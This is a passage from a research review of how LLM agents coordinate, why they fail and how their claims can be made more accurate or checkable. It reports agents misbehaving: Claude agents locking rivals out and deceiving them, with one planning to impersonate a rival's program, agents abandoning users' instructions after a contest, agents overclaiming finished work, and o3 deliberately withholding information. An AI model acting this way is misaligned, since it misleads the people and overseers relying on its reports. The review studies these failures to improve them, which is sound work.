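| The answers match | 95% | 30% | 0.93 |
| The answers differ | 5% | 70% | 0.22 |

These percentages are invented, but they show that the strength of a reply as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs when the reading is shared. For "agreed", the ratio is 99 to 95, or about 1.04. For a matching answer, it is 95 to 30, or about 3.2. Raising the orchestrator's belief to 0.9 would take 20 independent replies of "agreed", and repeated confirmations from one subagent aren't independent, because they all rest on the same reading.

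If the two act together successfully only when they share a reading, and the gain and loss are still 1 and 9, the orchestrator should go ahead after a matching answer but not after "agreed". Going ahead would gain about 0.27 on average after a matching answer and lose about 0.9 after "agreed". If the orchestrator asks the question every time and goes ahead only after a match, which happens in 82% of cases, it gains an average of 0.22 per job.

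This works only if the two readings lead to different answers and the subagent answers without seeing the orchestrator's choice, as in the multiple-choice test that Liu and colleagues used.

### How real agents differ from the theory

Researchers have begun to adapt these ideas to language models. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) outline an experiment in *Who Knows Who Knows?* to study how approximate common knowledge might emerge. In it, several agents would have to align their beliefs about keys and doors by talking.

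Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's argument that rational people who have always had the same information should hold the same probabilities. Two copies of a model with different prompts come closer to having had the same information than any two people do, while models from different companies may not come close at all. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites a finding by Hayler and colleagues that in very simple games, leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. This is consistent with copies sharing more assumptions, but it doesn't directly test their priors.

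The theorem also assumes that both parties update correctly on what they hear. Aumann allowed that people might keep disagreeing because each suspects the other of systematic bias, and AI agents have good reason to suspect this of each other. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, copies of one model could see each other's bets and still grew more confident of winning on average, even though correct updating should have moved the sum of their bets closer to 100%.

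What an agent tells its partner may also differ from what it would say elsewhere. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compared two debating agents' public positions with those they gave off the record. When the researchers varied the agents' relationship, one agent's public agreement with its partner often became very high, while its off-the-record agreement stayed considerably lower. The other agent's public and private answers differed little. In such a case, the first agent's public statements are poor evidence of what it would do after the conversation ends.

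An agent may understand the plan and intend to follow it, but be unable to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things they have no means of doing in their deployment. For example, an agent with no scheduler and no memory between sessions can sincerely agree to check the invoices tomorrow. If the orchestrator is 93% sure that the subagent shares its reading, and there is an independent 5% chance that the subagent can't carry out its part, the probability of joint action falls to 88%, below the 90% threshold.

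Finally, Halpern and Moses usually count a processor as knowing everything that follows from the information it has, even if it never works it out. Language models often fail to use information they have been given, as Chen and colleagues' assistants did in most of the errors they made. The generals in the proof also follow a fixed rule, so the same information always leads to the same action, whereas a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. A subagent might therefore answer "a blank" when the orchestrator asks about missing dates, and an hour later write code that produces an error message instead.

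## How much do inaccurate claims contribute to coordination failures?

Inaccurate claims probably cause a minority of coordination failures between agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) sorted 50 failures of paired coding agents by cause and attributed about a third to broken or uncheckable promises. But pairs did about as badly when the researchers blocked all messages, which also removed every false claim. Agents also fail because they ignore accurate messages, withhold help, lack the skill for the job or never reach a decision.

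### Two coding agents on one project

Khatua and colleagues wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software projects. In each task, two agents each had to add a different feature to the same version of a project. The researchers wrote a joint solution to confirm that the two features were compatible, but the features usually required changes to overlapping code. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the project, so it couldn't see its partner's changes. The agents could message each other at any time. At the end, software merged both sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if every test passed.

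For comparison, a single agent added both features alone.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, with messages | Two agents, no messages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Average | 31.9% | 17.1% | 17.6% |

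Pairs of agents that could send messages succeeded about 46% less often than a single agent. The paper's abstract reports a 30% loss, but its counts support the larger figure.

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions and made no significant difference to success. They did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes touch the same lines. With a plain merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks when they could talk and 13.9% when they couldn't. But when Khatua and colleagues also used software to clean up simple conflicts, the two figures were the same. The messages seem to have mainly prevented conflicts that software could resolve anyway.

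This comparison is the study's best causal evidence about false claims. An agent that receives no messages can't be misled by one, yet pairs without messages did far worse than a single agent, so the gap between one agent and two doesn't depend on false claims. False claims might still explain why exchanging messages didn't help. If accurate messages raised success by five points and inaccurate ones lowered it by five, the experiment would show no change.

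Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers divided the work. They deliberately chose overlapping features, which a sensible manager might give to a single agent. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Assuming that every agent's feature had to work, some of that fall is expected because more parts could fail. If each agent had an independent 83% chance of getting its part right, the success rates would be 69%, 57% and 47%. The actual rates fell faster, so adding agents also made each one's part harder.

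### A promise missing from the merged code

In one failed run, the agents needed a constructor, the code that sets up a new object, to accept two new settings, "fallback_processor" and "max_batch_size". Agent A promised to add both settings to the constructor's list of inputs, its documentation and the code that stores them. The offer made sense because two agents editing the same lines could have caused a merge conflict, but it made both features depend on A's work.

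Agent A later reported, with a tick, that it had added both settings on line 26. Its partner didn't question the report and couldn't open A's copy to check. After the merge, the constructor accepted only "fallback_processor", and a test that supplied "max_batch_size" failed.

A's report may have been true when A sent it, even though the setting is missing from the merged code. A may never have made the edit, or the merge may have dropped it. In another of Khatua and colleagues' examples, the merge lost one agent's additions without reporting a conflict. A log of A's edits would show whether A overclaimed or the merge dropped the edit, which can't be determined from the merged code alone.

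Khatua and colleagues classified this kind of failure as a failure of commitment, in which an agent doesn't do what it promised or makes a promise its partner can't check. They read 50 failed runs and put 32% in this category. In 26%, the agents failed to exchange information, for example because one never answered a direct question. The largest category, at 42%, was failures of expectation, in which an agent clearly explained what it was doing but its partner carried on as if it hadn't.

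More accurate claims would have prevented few of the failures in the largest category, because the partner already had an accurate account and didn't use it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training makes models wary of statements they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a partner whose work they can't see. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The 32% figure is rough because it comes from only 50 runs. Even if those runs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 21% to 46%. The researchers also knew that every run had failed, and they didn't count broken promises in successful runs. Some broken promises may have done no harm.

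In another run, two agents agreed on where to work but not on what to build. They were extending a function that groups items in a list. One feature was a setting that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The agents exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words in total, mostly about which lines each would edit. One agent said the setting should be "False" by default. The other later reported it as "True", and neither mentioned the difference. The wrong value was visible in the status report, so a partner that read the report closely could have caught the mismatch.

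Agents that avoided merge conflicts mentioned more line numbers and file names. They were also more likely to begin with a plan. Runs that began with one had a conflict rate of 29.4%, compared with 51.5% for the others. The researchers didn't assign agents to begin with a plan, so differences between the agents or tasks may explain part of the gap. Precise line numbers also would not have settled the default value.

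### Coordinates that meant different things

Two agents can mislead each other with a true statement if they use the same notation differently. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a six-by-six maze. Each agent's map hid about half the squares, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to get from the start to the goal by talking to each other and agreeing on every move.

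In one run between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent described squares by row, then column, while the second put the column first. Neither explained its system. Both placed the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order, so the matching descriptions hid the difference.

The second agent then correctly reported a wall at (1,2), which in its notation meant the square below the start. The first agent took it to mean the square to the right. Its map showed that square as open, but it accepted the correction and apologised. It had also wrongly reported a clear path below the start, where the square was hidden on its map. Both agents then favoured moving down, into the wall.

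Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes. They also gave single agents both half-maps, to check that combining the maps wasn't the main difficulty. Almost every model did reliably worse with a copy of itself than alone. On a score where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer, pairs of o3 averaged 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39, although both models could solve the mazes alone.

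In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 opened its conversation by specifying its coordinate system, listing what it could see and asking about particular hidden squares. GPT-4.1 mini opened by explaining some symbols and suggesting sharing what was near the start. Across many runs, pairs that established such basics did better, even after the researchers adjusted for model family and route length.

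In a follow-up experiment, when o3 wrote the first message and GPT-4.1 mini took over from it, the pair did substantially better than two GPT-4.1 minis that had started without o3. Bringing in o3 later helped less. This is causal evidence that a good opening prevents failures. It doesn't isolate the effect of defining the coordinates, because o3's message also supplied facts and a plan.

Copies of the same model had 40% lower odds of openly disagreeing than pairs of different models. That fits the idea that copies fill gaps in a message the same way. But copies could also disagree less openly because they miss the same problems, and the two agents that confused rows with columns were both copies of Grok 3.

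### Agreements that agents then dropped

Agents can also understand an agreement and still not carry it out. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* tested this in a game in which two agents buy from a shared stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent earns points from private projects that need particular combinations of resources. The agents send up to five messages each, then order at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any resource, neither earns anything.

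Pairs of agents drawn from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 2,880 rounds. Talking helped far more than it did in CooperBench. In the games where the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward when they could talk and 18.0% when they couldn't. Talking may have helped more here because dividing a stock of resources is more like deciding who edits which lines than like designing compatible code.

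A model judge labelled each round. According to its labels, agents understood the situation differently in 21.4% of rounds, abandoned an agreement in 17.1%, and recovered from a misunderstanding in 23.8%. These labels agreed only moderately with human ones, and agreement was weakest for recoveries (0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds, and the judge found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of those rounds. Some agents proposed a split and then worked out a new order without referring to their proposal. Others abandoned a plan once they noticed a more rewarding option. A sentence such as "I'll take six stone" may be sincere when the agent writes it, but it poorly predicts what the agent will order.

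These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much the abandoned agreements mattered. They imply that agents ordered too much in about 38% of rounds with an abandoned agreement and 11% of the others. If the abandoned agreements caused the whole difference, they would account for this share of the excess orders:

0.417 × (1 − 0.11 / 0.38) ≈ 0.30

The true share could be lower, because harder rounds may produce both more abandoned agreements and more excess orders.

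Another experiment removed most of the misunderstandings by showing Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each other's projects before the conversation began. Mismatched models fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but abandoned agreements hardly changed (14.8% and 13.8%). The pairs' joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, closing about 28% of the gap.

Private context therefore caused some of the loss, but sharing it didn't make agents keep their promises. Sharing it also made them more likely to repeat a disappointing but valid deal unchanged in the next round (46.7% of such deals, up from 23.1%), perhaps because they settled on a plan early and didn't reconsider it.

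### Agents that took each other for saboteurs

A wrong belief about a partner's intentions can do more damage than a wrong belief about the task. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one server program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents found their work replaced or shut down.

Agents from every model tested quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. This was wrong at first, because each agent was only following its own instructions. But many responded by locking the others out or stopping their programs, so the obstruction became deliberate. Some also deliberately misled the others. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's version so that the rival would leave it alone.

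The conflict began with three incompatible instructions, not an inaccurate claim, and they would have caused trouble even if every agent had known about the others. But an agent that understood the situation could have stopped and asked a person which language to use, so the mistaken suspicion probably explains much of the escalation. A version in which the agents knew about each other from the start would have shown how much, but Anthropic didn't run one.

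Newer models were much better at recovering. Agents reached a truce in 98% of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs across models, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

A truce between agents isn't always what their users want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent privately looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

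### Failures that don't need a false claim

An agent can damage a shared task just by not answering. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and assigned them tasks that each needed four pieces. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Sending information cost nothing, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

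To find the source of the problem, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. Software either requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf or answered every request truthfully. The scores are percentages of what perfect play would achieve.

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Replies automated |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
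| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

o3 could clearly do the task, since it scored 94.9% when software handled the replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared information well but often failed to request what it needed or submit finished work. An orchestrator that saw only the low scores might blame both on poor communication, although the two models need different help.

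Yadav and colleagues attribute o3's failures to deliberate withholding, and its private reasoning often supports this. But the agents could also answer late or send false values, and automating the replies fixed all three problems at once. Deliberate withholding explains o3-mini's results less well. When o3-mini agents made their own requests, they answered 94.6% of requests truthfully, and their score fell only when software issued the requests. The automated requests may have overwhelmed them.

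Other groups fail because they never agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent began with its own number. The group could choose any of these starting numbers, and no agent gained from a particular choice. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Groups using the larger of the two Qwen3 models reached one in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller model.

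Most of the failed groups ran out of time, which is easier to deal with than false agreement because an orchestrator can see that the group hasn't decided. This is the opposite of what happened in the group discussions in which agents settled on wrong answers too quickly. The failed groups may have struggled to converge because agents choosing an arbitrary number have no evidence or confident expert to follow.

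Suspicion also lowered success in these runs. None of them contained a malicious agent, but the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the prompt warned that there might be one. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports failures in groups where established algorithms guarantee agreement. Applying such an algorithm to the agents' proposals restored agreement when every agent could hear from all the others, so the task was possible.

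Other failures come from weak skill and conversations that drift off task. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) paired a designer agent with a programmer agent and asked them to write "a mathematical game of Fibonacci". The researchers tried 12 pairings of seven open-weight models. One pair began with a correct program and kept it. Three began with a correct program but drifted away from it after 3, 21 and 69 rounds, and never recovered. The other eight never produced a correct program.

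The obvious explanation for those eight pairs is that the models couldn't do the task or didn't understand the vague request. In most of the pairs that drifted, the designer led the conversation towards a related topic. Conversations could run for up to 10,000 rounds with no rule for stopping at a correct answer, so the setup may have partly caused the drift. Basu and colleagues didn't check the agents' claims about their work, but one pair of Qwen3 agents wrote code that compiled every time without ever solving the task, so a report that it compiled would have been true but misleading.

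### How large is the share?

To measure the effect of inaccurate claims, researchers would have to change a true claim to a false one and keep everything else the same. In all of these experiments, they instead changed something broader, then labelled or counted what happened.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they labelled or observed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Khatua and colleagues | Whether agents could send messages | Broken promises, ignored plans, unanswered questions |
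| Davidson and colleagues | Which model wrote the opening messages | Whether agents established basic facts |
| *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* | Whether agents could talk or see each other's projects | Mismatched models, abandoned agreements, recoveries |
| Anthropic's migration test | Which Claude model took part | Suspicion, force, truces |
| Yadav and colleagues | Whether software made requests or replies | Reasons for withholding |
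| Berdoz and colleagues | Model, group size, warnings about malicious agents | Valid agreements, timeouts |
| Basu and colleagues | Which models worked together | Drift, repetition, correct programs |

Anthropic's test with a lying scout varied the accuracy of claims, but a single agent made all the decisions, so the test doesn't show how often a false report would ruin joint work.

Two of the estimates above are close to a third, at 32% of the hand-sorted coding failures and at most about 30% of the excess orders in the negotiation game. The similarity is partly coincidental, because the coding figure includes promises that couldn't be checked but weren't necessarily false, while the negotiation figure covers agreements that agents abandoned for any reason. Neither estimate applies to a group that has no agreement to break, such as the agents that couldn't choose a number.

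Khatua and colleagues cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), which identifies misalignment between agents as a major category of failure. That category covers more than inaccurate claims, so it doesn't show how much those claims contribute either.

The share also depends on what counts as a cause. In the run with the missing constructor setting, the task might have succeeded if A had reported accurately, if its partner had checked the report, or if the plan had given both features to one agent. A single failure can have several causes, and if removing any one of them would have prevented it, the failure counts toward the share for each. The shares can therefore add up to more than 100%.

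### Repairs and newer models

Agents sometimes catch a false claim before it does any damage. In one of the mazes, Gemini 2.5 Flash told Grok 3 mini that the next square was a wall and suggested going back. Grok 3 mini replied that, according to the map Gemini had shared earlier, the square was a clear path. Gemini reread its map, admitted the mistake and agreed to the move. Grok 3 mini could correct the claim because it had seen the map, whereas the coding agent's partner had only a tick as evidence.

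Visible failures also prompt repairs. In the negotiation game, agents repeated the same orders only 0.6% of the time after ordering too much and earning nothing, but 29.2% of the time after a deal that was valid but worse than it could have been. This suggests that agents learn more readily from an obvious failure than from an agreement that loses them points.

The coding and maze results come mostly from models released in 2025, so current models may do better. Anthropic compared newer models by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build an online game over 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but few of their proposed changes reached the main version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes in. All the games were poor, even when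 the agents coordinated more smoothly.

Training agents together might improve coordination further. Khatua and colleagues expect it to reinforce useful habits that appeared in some of their successful runs, such as confirming who will do what, but they didn't test this. Nath and colleagues found some support for the idea in simulations, where they trained agents to allow for a partner's reinterpretations. Anthropic's comparisons can't show whether such training explains the progress of newer Claude models, because those models differ in many other ways. Agents rewarded only for merged code might also learn to stay out of each other's files, as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did, without reporting more accurately.

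## What makes these claims more accurate or easier to check?

Training can make stated confidence much more accurate, at least on questions with known answers. Claims about finished work, or about whether two agents mean the same thing, need checks that don't rely on the sender's word, such as a log, a test run or a separate answer from the other agent. Each remedy misses some kinds of error, so a developer has to choose one that suits the claim.

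### Training for accurate confidence

When developers train a model to reason, they usually give it 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from this reward:

Reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

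Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 95% scores 0.24 on average, while one that states 60% scores 0.36, the highest average possible for that answer. In general, a model that states an answer's true probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

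Some other scoring rules would spoil that incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.19 points on average, but it could lose nothing by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

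| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 points, but it became more useful for choosing which answers to recheck. It scored 0.68 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

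Several other papers use the same idea. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users who tolerate different amounts of risk. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score directly to the confidence figure a model writes, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

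All of these methods require knowing which answers were right. To check "I ran all the tests", a developer could use the log. To check "we agree", the developer would have to ask both agents the same question and compare their answers. Damani and colleagues tested neither kind of claim, so their results don't show that such training would make an agent's claims about its work or its partner more accurate.

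### Rewarding an honest "I couldn't finish"

OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure on impossible tasks, and the model was deceptive far less often than o3.

Later OpenAI models still overclaimed: GPT-5.5 in Apollo Research's test and the GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench. The GPT-5.6 models may have done so partly because the OverclaimBench reviews were possible to finish, and a model that has learned to report a broken tool may not have learned to report that it stopped early. OpenAI may also have changed its training in the meantime, so these results don't prove that the reward stopped working.

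A developer could cover early stopping by adding long but feasible tasks and having the grader compare each report with the log. This takes more work, because someone has to build tasks that software can verify as complete. Rewarding admissions too heavily is also risky, since Bottman and Oblomkov's models rejected many correct programs when the reward for finding bugs was too high.

### Attaching evidence to a claim

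A claim has to be specific before anyone can test it against records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) narrows a firm's statement that "A person approves every external email" to cover only emails with attachments that one agent sent to external addresses in March, and specifies the version of the policy they had to meet. The firm fixes this wording before anyone reads the records. One verified exception then contradicts the claim, provided the log of approvals is complete. A configuration file can't settle the claim, because it doesn't record what the agent sent.

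The shop's subagent could similarly replace "I ran all the tests" with "I ran all 340 tests on the final version of the parser." A log showing 12 tests would contradict the second version, whatever the subagent meant by "all."

*Pramana* (2026) proposes a different check for each of four types of claim: measurements, citations, inferences and analogies. To check a measurement, the receiver fetches the source record and compares the values. To check a citation, it fetches the source and checks that the claim represents it faithfully. None of the four types covers a claim that two agents mean the same thing, and such a claim has no source record to fetch.

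*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links an agent's claims to evidence so that a person can review the agent's session. Ordinary software copies the agent's messages, commands and results without interpreting them. A model then groups these records into steps and adds labelled links, for example from a code change to the test that checked it. The reviewer starts at the final claim and follows the links back to the original command or file.

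In one demonstration, an agent using GPT-5.5 added a route-finding function to an established Python library and reported a passing test run. The links showed that the first tests checked only whether routes visited the required points in order. The agent later noticed that it hadn't handled missing points, fixed this and added a separate test.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two sessions but didn't measure whether reviewers caught more errors or saved time. The tool relies on a model to build the links. Because the model can get them wrong, the tool keeps the original records visible.

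*PCM* (2026) adapts the idea to messages between agents. A message can carry up to 16 log entries as evidence, each with a cryptographic proof that it belongs to the log. The entries must come from the sender's own run, so an agent can't support its claim with a test that another agent ran.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) lists what each kind of evidence supports. A signature supports a claim about who wrote a message, and a signed receipt supports a claim that someone received it. Cryptography can't make the message's content true, and the receipt doesn't establish that anyone did the work that was supposed to follow.

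### Holding back weak messages

An agent can also check its confidence before it sends anything. Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a cutoff for which answers to keep. Suppose a developer records the probability a model gave the right option on each of 100 questions with known answers, then sets the cutoff so that 95 of those right options reach it. For a new question, the model keeps every option that reaches the cutoff. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the options it keeps will include the right one about 95% of the time. An unsure model may keep several options or none.

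*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to filter messages between simulated robots. Each robot explored a house to answer questions such as where someone had left a cushion. When a robot saw an object, a language model judged whether its partner was looking for that object or for something likely to be near it. The robot sent a message only if the probability of that judgement reached a cutoff set using 20 practice homes.

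The test covered 420 questions in 70 homes. Pairs of robots that filtered their messages finished in 445 seconds on average, compared with 594 for robots that used a simpler search method and didn't communicate. Without the filter, sending messages brought little benefit over searching separately. Limiting robots to a similar number of randomly chosen objects didn't help either, so the gain came from choosing better messages, not just from sending fewer.

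The filter may be stricter than the textbook version. Zhang and colleagues describe cutoffs at the 60th and 82nd percentiles of the practice scores. If the filter uses those cutoffs, most comparable messages would fall below them, and the usual guarantee of including the right option wouldn't apply. The filter still worked in the experiment, but its error rate isn't known.

The method also needs labelled practice cases and the model's internal probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used the small Llama 3 8B because the leading closed models didn't provide those probabilities. The filter can't catch a confident misreading, since a subagent that is sure of the wrong meaning of "interface" would pass any cutoff.

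### Correcting confidence before sharing it

A receiver can correct stated confidence without retraining the sender. If the shop's subagent was right in 14 of the 20 cases where it said 90%, the orchestrator can read its next "90%" as 70%. To make this correction, the orchestrator needs past handoffs with known outcomes. If the subagent always says 90%, the correction doesn't help the orchestrator distinguish good reports from bad ones.

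Whether sharing confidence helps a group of agents depends on the models. Wan and colleagues compared ordinary discussion with a strategy that uses agents' confidence to combine their answers. On one set of medical cases, the strategy lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.9% to 52.6% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 81.6% to 85.8%. Better-calibrated confidence might make such strategies more reliable. Damani and colleagues found that weighting answers by the confidence a model was trained to report improved accuracy, but all the answers came from that one model.

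### Asking for more than "agreed"

In a read-back, the receiver repeats a message so the sender can correct any mistakes, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic control. The builder in the human Lego groups did something similar, and nearly all the groups succeeded. But the study had no groups without read-backs, so it can't show how much they helped.

An exact repetition shows only that the words arrived, so the orchestrator would have learned nothing more if the shop's subagent had repeated "keep the interface we settled on". A restatement in the subagent's own words, such as "I'll leave the main function's name and inputs unchanged", would have been more useful because the orchestrator could have noticed that it didn't mention the blank. But an omission is easier to overlook than an error. Asking the subagent what the parser should do with a missing date avoids that problem. In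 the earlier invented example, a matching answer was far stronger evidence than "agreed".

Liu and colleagues trained IoA-Prober-8B, the model they used in the study of real meetings, to come up with questions that expose disagreements. They started with Qwen3-8B and trained it to imitate questions that GPT-5.4 wrote for 300 artificial conversations. The training set included only questions that drew different answers from the simulated participants and that a judge accepted as exposing a genuine disagreement.

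The model then learned by trial and error on the full training set of 1,200 conversations. It wrote several sets of questions for each conversation, and sets with higher F1 scores earned more reward. Its F1 on the false-agreement benchmark rose from 28.0% to 51.8%. Imitation alone reached at most 38.1%, and trial and error alone reached 31.3%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the questions improved agents' work. Teams of Qwen3-8B agents discussed hard coding problems and the hidden-profile tasks that Li and colleagues had built. If the agents' answers to a question differed, they discussed the task again.

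| What the agents did | Coding problems solved | Hidden-profile tasks solved |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Discussed the task | 21.6% | 24.6% |
| Also reconsidered whether they disagreed | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Also answered questions from Qwen3-8B | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| Also answered questions from GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Also answered questions from IoA-Prober-8B | 25.0% | 35.4% |

Asking the agents to look for disagreements themselves barely helped. On the hidden-profile tasks, questions from Qwen3-8B and IoA-Prober-8B led to further discussion equally often and added a similar number of rounds (1.57 and 1.74), so extra discussion doesn't explain the gains from better questions. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents also improved with IoA-Prober-8B's questions, by 2.7 points on coding and 7.6 on hidden profiles.

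The size of the effect is uncertain because a gain of 10.8 points on 65 hidden-profile tasks is seven more right answers. Those tasks also depend on unshared facts, so the questions may have helped by bringing out those facts rather than by revealing different readings of the same words.

The method adds about 4.5 questions per conversation, and every agent has to answer them. IoA-Prober-8B misses many disagreements that depend on private context. Liu and colleagues advise developers to have participants confirm a disagreement before anyone acts on it.

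Agents also need to remember what they agreed. Chen and colleagues designed a record for personal assistants that lists who proposed each arrangement and whether it is confirmed, limited in scope, pending, revised or rejected. An assistant's proposal stays pending until the user accepts it. Before the assistant takes an action with outside effects, a model finds the relevant entry, and fixed rules require confirmation if the proposal is pending or rejected. The shop's orchestrator could use such a record to show what "the interface we settled on" refers to. But the model that writes the record can make mistakes, and if the check itself fails, the action goes ahead.

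### Checking agents' facts against each other

Wan and colleagues designed the ReGround method to keep false statements out of a team's shared notes. Each agent first lists the facts it holds privately. A model picks the two agents whose facts conflict most. The other agents supply evidence for and against each side, and an adjudicator decides which of the two is more likely to be wrong. The process repeats until there are three suspects. A model then scores each suspect's facts against those of the remaining agents to identify the misleading agent.

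The system next splits the shared notes into single facts and removes any that the trusted agents' evidence contradicts or doesn't support. The team then answers the question from the repaired notes.

| Average over seven models and three settings | Ordinary discussion | ReGround |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Identified the misleading agent | 14.3% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy of the rebuilt notes | 43.1% | 73.8% |
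| Answered the question correctly | 64.7% | 73.6% |

Wan and colleagues report these improvements as average relative gains of 309.0%, 82.9% and 17.6%. The first looks large mainly because ordinary discussion almost never identified the misleading agent.

The main test favoured ReGround because exactly one agent was misleading. In harder tests, the score rose from 45.2% to 60.8% with several misleading agents, and from 26.4% to 49.7% when the false information was spread across agents. ReGround needs many extra model calls, including about 20 to find the misleading agent before any repair begins, based on a rough count of its prompts.

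In a hidden profile, where only one agent knows the truth, a method that trusts the better-supported side can reject that agent. The method also compares facts, not interpretations, so it would find no conflict between two agents that write the same sentence but mean different things.

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues showed agents the shared notes either before or after they had discussed their private evidence. Agents gained little from seeing accurate notes early, but seeing corrupted notes early consistently made the results worse. Developers could therefore take the easier precaution of having agents discuss their private evidence before they see the notes.

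### What the receiver can do alone

An orchestrator can inspect the result instead of relying on the report, by running the tests, reading the database or opening the pull request. This is worth the effort if false reports are common enough. Suppose a false report wastes an hour, and a five-minute check always catches it. If 7% of reports are false, roughly the share of success claims that were false in Advani's customer-service tests, checking saves an average of 4.2 minutes per report, which is less time than the check takes. If 32% are false, as in BABA-Bench, it saves about 19 minutes, well over the time it takes.

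An agent's past accuracy can help people decide whether to check it. *Grading the Narrators* borrows a method from scholars of hadith (reports about the Prophet Muhammad). These scholars graded each person in the chain that had passed a report on. The paper's system holds back a claim if the weakest source in its chain has a poor grade, and gives more weight to claims that arrive through independent chains. Both rules worked in a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. But the procedure for updating the grades missed the source with the most faults, so an unreliable agent can keep a good grade. A new agent has no record, and an agent with a good record on easy tasks may be less accurate on hard ones.

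Access to evidence can matter more than the make-up of a group. When Pitre and colleagues let groups of agents look up sources for questions that drew on several documents, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing a group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

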